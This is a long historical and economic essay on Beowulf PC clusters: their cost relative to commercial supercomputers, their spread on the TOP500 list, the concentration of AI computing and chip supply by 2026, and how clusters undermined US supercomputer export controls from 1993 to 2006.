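These ratios can mislead a buyer who needs a large machine, because they hold only if adding more PCs gives a proportional increase in speed. With perfect scaling, matching the SP-2 on the NAS benchmarks would have taken the equivalent of about 17 Lokis, or 266 nodes, and cost roughly $0.9 million, a quarter of the SP-2's price. Hill admits that Beowulfs did not yet scale easily to hundreds of processors. In 1996, a buyer who needed the SP-2's full speed on a tightly coupled problem still had to buy a similar supercomputer.

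Hill also concedes that an Origin could come close to Loki's $58 per megaFLOP/s, but he objected to the price of its memory. At list price, two gigabytes of memory for an Origin, the amount Loki had, cost more than all of Loki. Some of the cluster's advantage on large simulations therefore came from cheap memory rather than cheap arithmetic.

The most lopsided result in Hill's article comes from a very different kind of program, which produced photo-realistic images by following light along randomly chosen paths, a loosely coupled problem. Hyglac ran it 12% to 20% faster than an SP-2 that cost twenty times as much, though Hill does not say how many of the SP-2's processors did the work. A buyer who needed to run only this program could have gotten more than twenty times the performance per dollar from Hyglac. The advantage was much smaller for programs that kept the network busy.

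### Whether the saving was tenfold

In a conference abstract of January 1999, Warren and colleagues said that for some applications Avalon provided as much computing power as commercial machines costing nearly ten times as much. They had been more cautious in their prize entry the year before. As Route Fifty quotes it, the original $152,000 Avalon came within a factor of two or three of 64-processor machines from SGI, Cray and IBM, all of which cost $1 million or more. A machine that cost exactly $1 million would have been 6.6 times as expensive as Avalon and two or three times as fast. Avalon would then have provided 2.2 to 3.3 times as much computing power per dollar, so the claim of a nearly tenfold advantage depends on comparing it with machines that cost well over $1 million.

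The gravity code's standard test allows a rough check. A 64-processor Origin 2000 at Los Alamos ran it at 13.1 gigaFLOP/s, and the enlarged Avalon ran it at 16.2. If the Origin cost $1 million, Avalon delivered about four times as much performance per dollar. If the Origin cost about $2.4 million, which is the per-processor price in Linux Journal's comparison multiplied by 64, Avalon delivered about nine times as much. Prices had fallen since 1996, so the ratio for a buyer in 1998 was probably somewhere in between. However, the Origin result dates from 2000, and that machine may have had faster processors than those sold in 1998, in which case the comparison slightly understates Avalon's advantage.

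A cost advantage of "nearly ten times" was therefore possible when the program suited a cluster and the competing machine was expensive. For parallel scientific programs in general, three to five times seems a safer estimate, at least on purchase price.

### What the purchase price left out

Avalon's price included some labour. The supplier's charge for each node covered assembly, installing Linux and a three-year warranty on parts and labour. The team spent 56 hours unpacking the boxes and plugging in the cables for the full machine, and charged itself $100 an hour for this, or $5,600.

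Loki's accounts were less complete. The $51,379 covers the sixteen nodes and their network, but not labour or the front end, the computer through which people used the cluster. The front end had two processors, six fast disks and two tape drives. Warren and colleagues later published a timeline that gives Loki's price as $63,000, and the front end probably accounts for most of the difference. At the higher price, the ten-day gravity run comes to $72 per megaFLOP/s instead of $58.

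A cluster also costs money to run. Warren and colleagues put Avalon's electricity at about $15,000 a year and its floor space at $6,000. Maintenance took ten hours a week or less, which would cost up to $52,000 a year at the $100 an hour that the team charged for cabling. Over three years, these items could have added $219,000 to the purchase price of $313,000, for a total of about $532,000.

The team reported that Avalon supplied over 15,000 node-hours of production computing a week, and that equivalent time on Los Alamos's institutional machines would cost at least $45,000. At that rate, Avalon paid for itself in seven weeks, counting only its purchase price. Three years of equivalent time on the institutional machines would have cost $7 million, about 13 times Avalon's total cost.

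That ratio overstates the saving, because the laboratory's charges would presumably have fallen as it bought newer machines. If they had halved every eighteen months, three years of time would have cost about $3.8 million, and the ratio would have been about seven. The charges probably also paid for operators and consultants, whom Avalon's users did without. Even with a reasonable allowance for labour and power, the cluster is still cheaper, as long as it stays busy and the people looking after it already know how to run it.

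Warren and colleagues calculated that after about six years, the annual bill for the Avalon cluster's power and space would exceed the value of the computing it did. By then, new hardware of the same speed would cost only about $20,000.

The cost of programming is harder to estimate. The group's gravity code had been in development for over a decade, and cluster prices don't include that work. But the SP-2 and Cray's T3E also needed programs that passed messages, so their users had to do similar work. Ridge and colleagues say that most Beowulf users had come from earlier parallel machines and already knew the methods. A group that had only written sequential programs could easily have spent more on rewriting them than on a $50,000 cluster.

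The most sceptical estimate comes from *The Bladed Beowulf*, which Warren himself wrote with Feng and Weigle. It puts the saving at two- to fivefold and attributes part of it to bookkeeping. A supercomputer centre pays openly for its space, maintenance, administration and user support, while a home-built cluster gets many of these from its host institution without a bill. The work still takes staff time. The three researchers' own 128-processor cluster took days, arguably weeks, to install and configure, and at first it needed attention every day. They conclude that the advantage of clusters, especially large ones, is less compelling once the price includes the full cost of ownership.

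They had a reason to stress running costs, since they were promoting a cluster of low-power processors that used about 6 watts each under load, compared with 75 for a Pentium 4. Yet Warren's group chose Pentium 4s when it designed the Space Simulator in the summer of 2002. Warren and colleagues explain that their limits on space, power and cooling were not tight enough to justify the low-power design. For a laboratory with a suitable room, the choice still depended on purchase price. On the standard gravity test, 212 of the low-power processors reached 38.9 gigaFLOP/s, while 288 Pentium 4s reached nearly 180.

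By then, a buyer could also pay someone else to assemble the cluster. Before building the Space Simulator, the group asked several manufacturers for quotes and estimated that a commercial cluster would give about half the performance of a self-built one for the same money. Part of the markup paid for extras such as faster networks and management tools. Warren and colleagues thought many customers would find it acceptable. They recalled that five years earlier, the typical gap between a home-built Beowulf and a commercial machine had been tenfold, and manufacturers had narrowed that gap largely by selling clusters themselves.

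## How clusters spread, and what stayed concentrated

Los Alamos entered Avalon, then with 68 processors, for the June 1998 TOP500 list. It reached 19.2 gigaFLOP/s and ranked 315th. Warren said in a press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory (1998) that only a handful of companies made a computer that fast, and that none sold one for anywhere near Avalon's price. He expected hundreds or thousands of similar machines to follow, and thought the public would never hear about most of them.

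### From home-built machines to catalogue products

Five years later, universities and laboratories in many countries had built their own clusters. TOP500 (2003) lists self-made clusters in Canada, South Korea, Sweden and Japan, and one in Russia, where US export rules then restricted sales of fast computers. The University of Toronto's was the fastest, ranked 38th, with 512 Intel processors on gigabit Ethernet. The physics department at Rutgers University ranked 84th with 512 AMD processors and Fast Ethernet, the kind of network Loki used in 1996.

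By then, though, users had built only 23 of the 149 clusters on that list. Companies had assembled and sold the other 126. Twelve of the sellers were specialist cluster firms, and most of them had only one machine on the list. The most successful, Linux Networx, had six, including a cluster of 2,304 Intel processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that ranked third in the world.

Becker himself had moved into this business in 1998. He founded Scyld, which sold software for managing clusters, because he thought clusters were far too complex for people whose main job wasn't scientific computing. Large manufacturers followed. The Register (2004) reported that by late 2004 Hewlett-Packard (HP) was selling ready-made clusters of up to 512 servers.

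Some of the new buyers were oil exploration companies. Compagnie Générale de Géophysique, a French firm, had a 1,024-processor Dell cluster in 48th place in June 2003. Its Linpack speed was only 17% of its peak, compared with 69% for the Livermore cluster, which had a specialised network. The firm probably didn't mind, since much of survey data processing splits into independent pieces. The scores for such machines are also less exact than they look. Five IBM clusters with between 880 and 1,100 processors are all listed at 894.9 gigaFLOP/s, so most of these figures must be estimates.

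### Clusters on the TOP500 list

The early counts come from the TOP500 organisers' announcements, starting with TOP500 (2002). The figure for June 2004 comes from Network Computing's *Top Supercomputers Revealed* (2005).

| Edition | Clusters among the 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| November 2002 | 93 | 19% |
| June 2003 | 149 | 30% |
| November 2003 | 208 | 42% |
| June 2004 | 291 | 58% |
| November 2004 | 296 | 59% |
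| June 2005 | 304 | 61% |
| November 2005 | 360 | 72% |

Clusters became a majority of the TOP500 list in 2004. Jackson, writing in 2005, gave Becker some of the credit and described the machines as clusters "of this sort". That was generous, because TOP500 used the word for any machine assembled from workstations or PCs, and noted in November 2003 that special high-speed networks often connected them. Two years later, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2005), gigabit Ethernet connected 249 of the 500 machines, so about half the list had the sort of network a Beowulf builder would have chosen.

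Supercomputer sales became more concentrated as clusters spread. IBM and HP supplied 62% of the machines on the TOP500 list in November 2001 (TOP500, 2001) and 78% four years later. Most customers evidently preferred to pay a large company to build their machines, but buyers whom both companies refused could still have bought the same kinds of parts elsewhere or assembled the machines themselves.

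The label "cluster" now hardly distinguishes one large machine from another, since around nine in ten machines on the TOP500 list have been classed as clusters in recent years. The top ten in the November 2026 edition all consist of separate nodes joined by a network. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) gives the processor shares for that edition as 50.4% for Intel and 39.8% for AMD. About 90% of the list therefore uses processors from the two companies that supply most PCs, but these are server models, and 58% of the machines also have accelerators, separate chips that do most of the arithmetic.

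### What happened to the supercomputer makers

Much of the damage to the old supercomputer industry came before Beowulfs. Thinking Machines, whose CM-5 held the Linpack record in 1992, filed for bankruptcy in 1994, the year NASA was building Wiglaf. The machines that Mattson and Henry list as the record holders of the 1990s all used commercially available microprocessors. Cheap processors were already displacing custom ones, and clusters then extended the saving to the network and the software.

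Cray survived in several corporate forms. It had 39 machines on the list in November 2001, or 8%. In June 2003 its new X1 was the only vector supercomputer still in production in the United States, and the highest-ranked X1 was 112th on the list. Vector machines could still be very fast, but few customers would pay for one. Japan's Earth Simulator, a vector machine built by NEC, led five consecutive lists and was 2.6 times as fast as the runner-up in June 2003. It also reached 88% of its peak speed on Linpack, far more than any PC cluster.

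Cray did better by selling a small number of very large systems built around other companies' processors. In late 2017 it had 53 machines on the TOP500 list, about a tenth of the total, and they provided 19.5% of the list's performance, according to Digital Engineering's *TOP500 Report’s Vendor Trends Highlight Processor Use*. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray in 2019. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), six of the ten fastest machines use HPE's Cray EX design and its Slingshot network, with processors from AMD, Intel or Nvidia. Cray's specialised business is now mainly connecting, cooling and packaging other companies' chips.

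### Three meanings of access

Clusters made a given computing speed much more affordable. They helped somewhat with the skill needed to use it, but did very little to help people match the fastest machines in the world. The common claim that clusters gave everyone access to supercomputing therefore fits best when access means being able to afford a certain speed.

The price of a given computing speed fell sharply and has kept falling. TOP500's *Highlights* (2005) notes that the slowest machine on the June 2005 list had about as much computing power as all 500 machines on the first list, from June 1993, combined. In 1997, ASCI Red had a peak of 1.8 teraFLOP/s and filled 85 cabinets. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999, has a peak of about 1.6 teraFLOP/s at the same 64-bit precision, and it is much faster at the less precise arithmetic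 it was designed for.

Skill spread more slowly, because it depends little on hardware prices. Peter Lomdahl, a physicist at Los Alamos, moved his simulation of shock waves in metals to Avalon in about a day, but he had already won a Gordon Bell Prize with parallel code on a CM-5. A beginner would have had to write the parallel code first. Becker told Jackson in 2005 that hardware had become cheaper, but the cost of updating servers, tracking their software and sharing work between them had gone up. Scyld addressed this by installing the software on one master machine, from which all the others got it. This made clusters easier to run, but it didn't simplify the programming.

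Even for the richest owners, expertise could make up for having over 1,500 fewer processors. In June 2003, two IBM machines with the same architecture were both listed at 7.3 teraFLOP/s on Linpack. Lawrence Livermore's had 8,192 processors, while the one at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had 6,656 and a better version of the Linpack program. Livermore could have used the new version too, but its machine was too busy to retest.

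Cluster builders could not match the leaders, who could buy the same cheap parts in much larger numbers. ASCI Red had 9,216 Pentium Pros, the chip found in office PCs, while Loki had sixteen. In Mattson and Henry's list of records, the top speed rose from 2.6 gigaFLOP/s in 1990 to 1,340 in 1997, a factor of 515. More of the increase came from adding processors than from making each one faster. The number of processors in the record machine rose from 128 to 9,152, a factor of about 72, while the speed per processor rose only about sevenfold.

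The US Department of Energy paid for ASCI Red under a five-year, $900 million programme to simulate nuclear weapons without testing them. The department wanted a 100 teraFLOP/s machine early in the 21st century. Mattson and Henry thought the computer industry would eventually build one without help, but the department couldn't wait. Large buyers often pay to get faster machines sooner. A small laboratory could expect to afford the same speed several years later, but by then the large buyers would have moved on to even faster machines.

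A machine could drop off the TOP500 list quickly. The Space Simulator ranked 88th in June 2003, at 757 gigaFLOP/s. By November 2004 the slowest machine on the list ran at 850.6 gigaFLOP/s, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2004), so the Space Simulator no longer qualified, although it was still just as useful for simulating exploding stars.

The gap between the top and bottom of the list has also grown. The fastest machine was 146 times as fast as the 500th in June 2003 and 170 times as fast in November 2005. By November 2026 the ratio was about 770, based on figures in Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Even so, the 500th machine now runs at 2.857 petaFLOP/s, faster than the entire November 2005 list combined.

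### The largest AI machines

The same pattern is stronger in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 machines that operated or were planned between 2019 and 2025. The speed of the leading systems doubled every nine months, and their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. In March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis with 200,000 AI chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts of power.

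The leading machine's speed doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues attribute this about equally to more chips and faster chips, with the number of chips and the speed per chip each growing around 1.6-fold annually. Since the leading machine's cost doubled each year, speed per dollar improved by only about a quarter annually. A university with a constant budget could therefore buy a somewhat faster machine every year, but its speed relative to the leader's would halve each year. After five years at these rates, its relative speed would be one thirty-second of what it was at the start.

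More recent figures suggest that this growth trend has continued. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports November 2026 estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. The 96 sites in Epoch's data have computing power equal to 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips. The two largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, together provide 2.12 million H100-equivalents, so the larger must have at least 1.06 million. That is over five times the number of chips in Colossus twenty months earlier, while doubling every nine months would have given a 4.7-fold increase.

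The comparison is rough. Colossus's chips were mostly H100s or close relatives, but a site can contain several separate clusters, and its owner need not use them all for one job. Epoch AI also estimates some of its figures from satellite images and permits. In its general summary, which appears to predate the November figures, Epoch lists a different site as the largest, one that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It puts that site's computing power at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, its power capacity at 1.1 gigawatts and its capital cost at $35 billion, about 700,000 times the price of Loki.

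A few companies own most of this capacity. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the performance in their dataset rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the share held by governments and universities fell. About three quarters of the performance in the dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covered only a fraction of all AI supercomputers, so these shares are approximate.

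More people can use these chips than own them, because cloud companies rent them out. A researcher with a few hundred dollars can rent several H100s for a day. Renting makes a small amount of computing even more affordable than a Beowulf did, but the customer depends on a supplier who can see the account, keep records and end the service.

The TOP500 list largely misses this shift. It ranks only machines whose owners submit a result (The Next Platform, *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, 2025). Microsoft's Eagle, with 14,400 H100s, still ranks seventh, although the two largest AI sites average about 74 times as much computing power. The list's benchmark, Linpack, also measures 64-bit arithmetic, whereas AI training mostly uses less precise numbers. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems in November, the fewest ever. Its organisers blame the AI boom, which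 has made memory and other components hard for other buyers to get.

### Who supplies the chips and the networks

A Beowulf builder could easily change suppliers, but a buyer of leading AI chips has fewer alternatives. Nvidia is the main supplier, and AMD is its most direct competitor. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, but they use most of them in their own data centres or rent them to customers. On the June 2026 TOP500 list, 169 machines used one of two generations of Nvidia accelerators, and 32 used AMD accelerators.

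One company has dominated processors before. In 2005, Intel's were in 333 of the 500 machines. But Intel also sold very similar chips in ordinary PCs. Nvidia sells its fastest chips mainly to data centres, often in orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so it almost certainly knows who its biggest customers are.

The network has changed even more. Nvidia bought Mellanox, the leading maker of InfiniBand networks, in 2020, and its NVLink connects chips within a server or a rack at much higher speeds. By Nvidia's own count, its networking products connected 376 of the TOP500 machines in June 2026, though some of those products are Ethernet equipment for which substitutes exist. Still, a buyer can now get the processor, the network and much of the software from one firm, as a Cray customer once did.

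There are even fewer suppliers further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the leading AI chips, whoever designs them, and three companies make almost all the high-speed memory those chips need.

China's LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list since June 2026, shows that a large state-backed project can avoid these suppliers. It uses its own processor design and network, and has no accelerators. It beats the American machine El Capitan by about a fifth on Linpack. But on a benchmark that allows less precise arithmetic, which is closer to AI work, it reached 7.9 exaFLOP/s to El Capitan's 16.7. It also took nearly 14 million processor cores and 42 megawatts, far more than a group with $50,000 could manage.

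### Graphics cards and small desktop machines

The closest modern equivalent of a Beowulf node is a PC with a graphics card. Gamers pay for much of the development, and shops sell the cards to anyone. There are also small desktop computers with enough memory to hold large AI models. The table gives the makers' launch prices in 2025. Shops have often charged much more for the RTX 5090. Because of the memory shortage, all these prices are a poor guide to what a buyer would pay in late 2026.

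| Product | Launch price | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (gigabytes/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 (card only) | $1,999 | 32 | 1,792 |
| Framework Desktop, AMD processor | $1,999 | 128 | 256 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | $3,999 | 128 | 273 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M3 Ultra | $3,999 | 96 | 819 |

The graphics card offers more peak performance per dollar than a data-centre chip. At the 16-bit precision common in AI training, an H100 has a peak of about 990 teraFLOP/s and an RTX 5090 about 210, so five cards roughly match one H100. Five cards cost $10,000 at the launch price, while an H100 typically sold for $25,000 or more. The H100 therefore costs around 2.5 times as much, not counting the PCs needed to hold the cards. That ratio is slightly below the 1990s one, when a commercial parallel machine cost three to five times as much as a comparable cluster.

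The weak point is again the connection between nodes. Nvidia has left NVLink off its gaming cards since the generation it launched in 2022. An RTX 5090 can send at most 64 gigabytes a second through its slot in the PC, compared with 450 for an H100 over NVLink, and data moves far more slowly still over an ordinary network between machines. The 5090 also has less than half the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so a large model has to be split over more cards, which increases the communication between them.

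Small desktop machines have the opposite strengths. A DGX Spark has four times the memory of an RTX 5090 but reads it at less than a sixth of the speed. Its network port carries 200 gigabits (25 gigabytes) a second, and Nvidia advertises linking two of the machines. In late 2025, Apple added software that reduces the latency between Macs connected by Thunderbolt. These features make it easier to run a large model at home. Training one is much more demanding, and how demanding depends on how often the machines have to exchange data.

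Consumer hardware offers a choice of suppliers. Someone who can't buy from Nvidia can get a usable machine from Apple or from one of the many companies that sell AMD's chips, though programs written for Nvidia's software may need a lot of work to run well on these machines. About a dozen companies make RTX 5090 cards, but they all get the main chip from Nvidia. Nvidia also controls the standard driver, and in late 2017 it changed the licence for its GeForce drivers to forbid most uses in data centres. Linux gave no company comparable power to restrict how Beowulf owners used their machines.

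Some people try despite the licence. Playtech's *China deține în continuare cel mai puternic supercomputer din lume* (2026) reports that people in China are taking RTX 5090s apart and turning them into components for AI servers. This resembles the Beowulf idea because it uses a mass-market product for work for which its maker would rather sell a more expensive chip.

Matching the leaders this way would be much harder. It would take about five million RTX 5090s to equal the peak speed of 1.06 million H100s. The cards would cost $10 billion at the launch price, not counting computers, buildings or networks, and a buyer would struggle to order that many without attracting attention.

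## Export controls on supercomputers and the problem of clusters, 1993–2006

In the 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to sell fast computers to many buyers in Russia, China, India and other countries. The licences were meant mainly to keep the machines out of foreign weapons programmes, especially nuclear ones. But the rules applied to each computer separately, and the nodes of a Beowulf were ordinary PCs, each too slow to need a licence.

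### How the rules worked

Whether a sale needed a licence depended on the computer's speed, the country it was going to and, for several years, the kind of buyer. Officials expressed speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. As Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart explain in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, the formula combined the speed of each processor, the length of the numbers it handled and, to a lesser extent, how fast data could move inside the machine. One MTOPS roughly equalled one megaFLOP/s. An exporter could work out the rating, like peak speed, from the hardware without running a program.

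In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, agreed to supervise sales of the ten or so fastest models. In 1991 they replaced this list with a limit of 195 MTOPS. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because her company now built workstations that exceeded it. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS, but Japan would not go that high, and the limit became 1,500 in February 1994.

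In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence. Sales to tier 2, which included South America and parts of Asia, Africa and Eastern Europe, needed one for computers above 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries that worried officials more, including China, Russia, India and Israel. The limit there was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military buyers or anyone suspected of helping to spread weapons of mass destruction. Tier 4 countries, such as Iran, Iraq and Libya, could buy almost no fast computers from American companies.

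The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, reported in *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) that computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Sellers now had to judge for themselves whether a customer was civilian, which was particularly hard in China. Seventeen computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

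In November 1997, Congress tightened the rules by requiring sellers to notify the Commerce Department of any planned sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The government then had ten days to object. Officials also had to visit the computers after delivery. GAO thought these visits had limited value because they confirmed where a computer was but not what it was doing.

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), written for Congress, traces the later changes. From 1996 onwards, the table gives the limits for tier 3.

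| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Replaced a list of named models |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Four country tiers |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian | Advance notice needed only above 12,500, from August |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same limit for military and civilian buyers |
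| January 2001 | 85,000 | Tiers 1 and 2 merged |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | In force from March |
| 2006 | New unit | Adjusted peak performance replaced MTOPS |

(Most dates are those of the announcement. Some changes took effect months later.)

Between January 1996 and March 2002 the civilian limit rose 27-fold, doubling about every fifteen months. Officials were mostly following the market. According to GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), they set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected computers with eight mass-market processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available by early 2001. The March 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched the rating of a popular type of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. By 2004 most new desktop PCs were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so exporting many of them to a civilian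 buyer in Russia would have required a licence eight years earlier.

In January 2003 the government also freed most sales of general-purpose processors. It kept a licence requirement for military buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and for countries it accused of supporting terrorism. (Current US rules on AI chips, by contrast, restrict the processors themselves.)

Adjusted peak performance came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and sensitive technology. The measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies the speed of a vector processor by 0.9 and that of any other processor by 0.3, so a vector supercomputer reaches a given limit at a third of the peak speed of a machine built from PC processors. Buyers could still avoid the rule by buying PCs separately and connecting them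 later, because nobody had exported the complete machine.

### When a speed limit can work

Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out three premises that must all hold if such controls are to be effective:

1. Some problems of great importance to national security require fast computers, and people without them can solve those problems only badly or not at all.
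2. Some countries that worry the United States have the scientific and military ability to work on these problems.
3. The computers have features that allow governments to control who gets them.

Restricting sales of fast computers makes sense only if weapons work requires them and a hostile country could use the results. A country that can simulate an advanced fighter aircraft, for example, gains little if its factories can't build one. Even justified controls fail when buyers can easily get the machines some other way.

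The 1995 Stanford study had used the same premises to work out where a limit should go. Goodman and colleagues argued that controls fail below a certain speed, which they called the lower bound. This is the speed of the fastest computer that officials cannot realistically keep track of, or of the fastest one that countries of concern already have, whichever is higher. If the limit is below this speed, honest sellers still have to do the paperwork, but a determined buyer gets the machine anyway with little extra time, money or effort.

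The government had already accepted this argument for PCs. It controlled exports of nearly all computers to communist countries until January 1985, when it lifted controls on the first PCs. Factories in many countries were making millions of them, and nobody could track each one to its user. By 1995 larger machines were becoming hard to track too. Digital Equipment Corporation, for example, sold directly only to its large corporate customers and left the rest to dealers and other resellers. The owners of many multiprocessor computers could also make them faster by adding processor boards without the manufacturer's help.

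Goodman and colleagues put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade.

The upper bound depended on what military users needed. Every program has a minimum speed, below which its answers come too late to be useful. That minimum tends to fall slowly as methods improve, while the speed of uncontrollable computers rises quickly. Once those computers reach the minimum, export controls can no longer stop other countries from running the program. This had already happened with the design of the F-22, America's most advanced fighter, for which engineers used a Cray rated at only 958 MTOPS. The study found a group of military research programs whose minimum speeds started at around 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of operational uses, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, whose minimums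 started at around 10,000.

A limit of 7,000 MTOPS therefore made sense in early 1996, but by the study's forecast it would be out of date within about two years. The limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers is harder to explain, because the study considered that speed impossible to control and officials gave GAO no documents showing why they had chosen it.

GAO also found the study's evidence thin. The study listed the features that make a computer hard to control but gave only vague cut-offs for them. For example, it suggested that tracking might become difficult once a company had sold from 200 to several thousand machines. It claimed that the cost of preventing leaks was no longer tolerable but did not estimate it. GAO's own enquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy complete machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies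 and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

These are serious gaps, but the forecast was reasonably accurate. By August 2000 the White House expected a computer with four mass-market processors to reach 24,000 MTOPS that autumn.

The bigger omission was clustering, which Goodman and colleagues said they had considered only minimally. They did warn that clustering could defeat the controls, because the third premise would fail if the industry moved from proprietary supercomputers to uncontrollable building blocks that users could combine into powerful machines. The study was published in November 1995, about a year after Sterling and Becker had built Wiglaf.

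### Clusters above the limit

By December 2000 GAO had concluded that the controls were ineffective, because countries of concern could exceed the limit by connecting many uncontrolled computers. It reported that people had built clusters from readily available parts rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. An advisory committee to the Commerce Department had given the 70,000 figure in May 1999, and Lawrence Livermore confirmed it in February 2000.

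Officials at Los Alamos told GAO that people around the world, including in China and India, knew how to build clusters. Laboratory staff were in touch with some of them and worked on similar technical problems. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox had reported in 1999 that Chinese users were connecting slower machines to get more computing power.

The Indian Weather Bureau installed a Cray X-MP in 1986, but American safeguards kept other Indian scientists from using it. According to Goodman and colleagues, frustration with such restrictions and with the price of foreign supercomputers led Indian engineers to design parallel machines around commercially available chips. The best known, the Param 8600 of 1992, had 64 processors and a peak of 1.5 gigaFLOP/s, roughly equal to the 1,500 MTOPS limit the United States adopted two years later. By 1995, institutions in India and five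 other countries, including Russia, Canada and Germany, had installed more than thirty Param systems.

The Param's designers had to build a special-purpose computer from commercial chips. Clustering made this step much easier. GAO's report includes photographs of a cluster at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India and a Beowulf at Clemson University in South Carolina. Another Indian computer centre advertised a design that connected workstations with commercially available networks. That centre was on the Commerce Department's list of foreign buyers who posed an unacceptable risk of contributing to weapons of mass destruction or missiles.

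GAO gives no speed for either Indian cluster. Its evidence shows that a tier 3 country could build clusters and that clusters could exceed the limit, but not that India already had one rated at 70,000 MTOPS. Still, a cluster didn't need to be very large to pass 28,000 MTOPS. The fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 were rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so seven to ten of them together had that much theoretical speed.

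Adding up ratings like this is a poor measure of useful speed. GAO itself warned against multiplying a single machine's rating by the number of processors in a cluster, because this ignores the time it takes to distribute work and exchange results. Livermore estimated that clusters performed at best about a third as well as the leading parallel computers of the time. But it also thought clustering had become much easier in the previous three years, and that connecting the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost.

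The figure of 70,000 was probably not the maximum for clusters either. Avalon, which cost $313,000, had a peak of 149.2 gigaFLOP/s in 1998. By a rough conversion to MTOPS, that was about 21 times the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 at the time, though the formula may have rated clusters lower than simple addition would.

### The search for a better measure

By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was outdated even for single computers. It depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast the processor could get data from memory. Experts at a 1997 meeting had found that the real performance of delivered systems could differ from the MTOPS estimate by up to a factor of two.

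The Commerce Department's advisory committee examined three alternatives. The first was to count processors, so that officials would not have to keep changing the limit as chips got faster, but the industry could not agree on what counted as a processor. The second compared power consumption with speed and the size of the box, so equally fast computers in different cases could get different ratings. The third was the Linpack benchmark, which the committee thought deserved further study, but the result depended partly on the operating system, which an exporter might not know. GAO concluded that none of these measures would solve the problem of clusters, because all three applied to individual computers.

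GAO collected nine further ideas without judging whether they were practical. One was to require a licence for any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500 list, or to reach a certain rank on it, so that the limit would rise automatically. Another was to rate a computer at the speed it would reach with all its processor slots full. This would catch buyers who planned to add processors, but not those who planned to connect several computers. Remote monitoring needed the owner's cooperation, and even then officials could not tell from the data what the computer was being used for.

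Restricting network equipment would have dealt with clusters more directly. But companies around the world made it, and industry representatives thought only some high-end products could be controlled, because these were proprietary and their users needed the manufacturer's support. Myrinet was probably one of these products. Without it, a foreign laboratory would have run tightly coupled programs more slowly, but could still have built an Ethernet cluster.

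Software was at least as hard to restrict, since anyone could download Linux. The government announced new limits in January 2001, but Greg Lindahl wrote in a post to the Beowulf mailing list, *Fact Sheet on Export Controls on High Performance Computers* (2001), that it had not extended the controls to more kinds of software. As he understood the rules, Scyld's Beowulf software remained uncontrolled, although Iraq could use it to build a machine above the limit. Lindahl was a cluster specialist, not an export official, but his reading is consistent with the view of most experts GAO interviewed that general-purpose software could not be controlled.

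Livermore's analysis discussed a simpler response, which was to raise the limit to the speed clusters could reach, then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. The government would stop trying to control computing power that anyone could assemble but would still require licences for faster machines, such as ASCI Red. Its peak of 1.8 teraFLOP/s in 1997 was already roughly 26 times 70,000 MTOPS, and a processor upgrade in 1999 raised it to about 3.2 teraFLOP/s. GAO's finding therefore shows that a limit below the speed of clusters was ineffective, but not that controls on the largest machines would have been useless.

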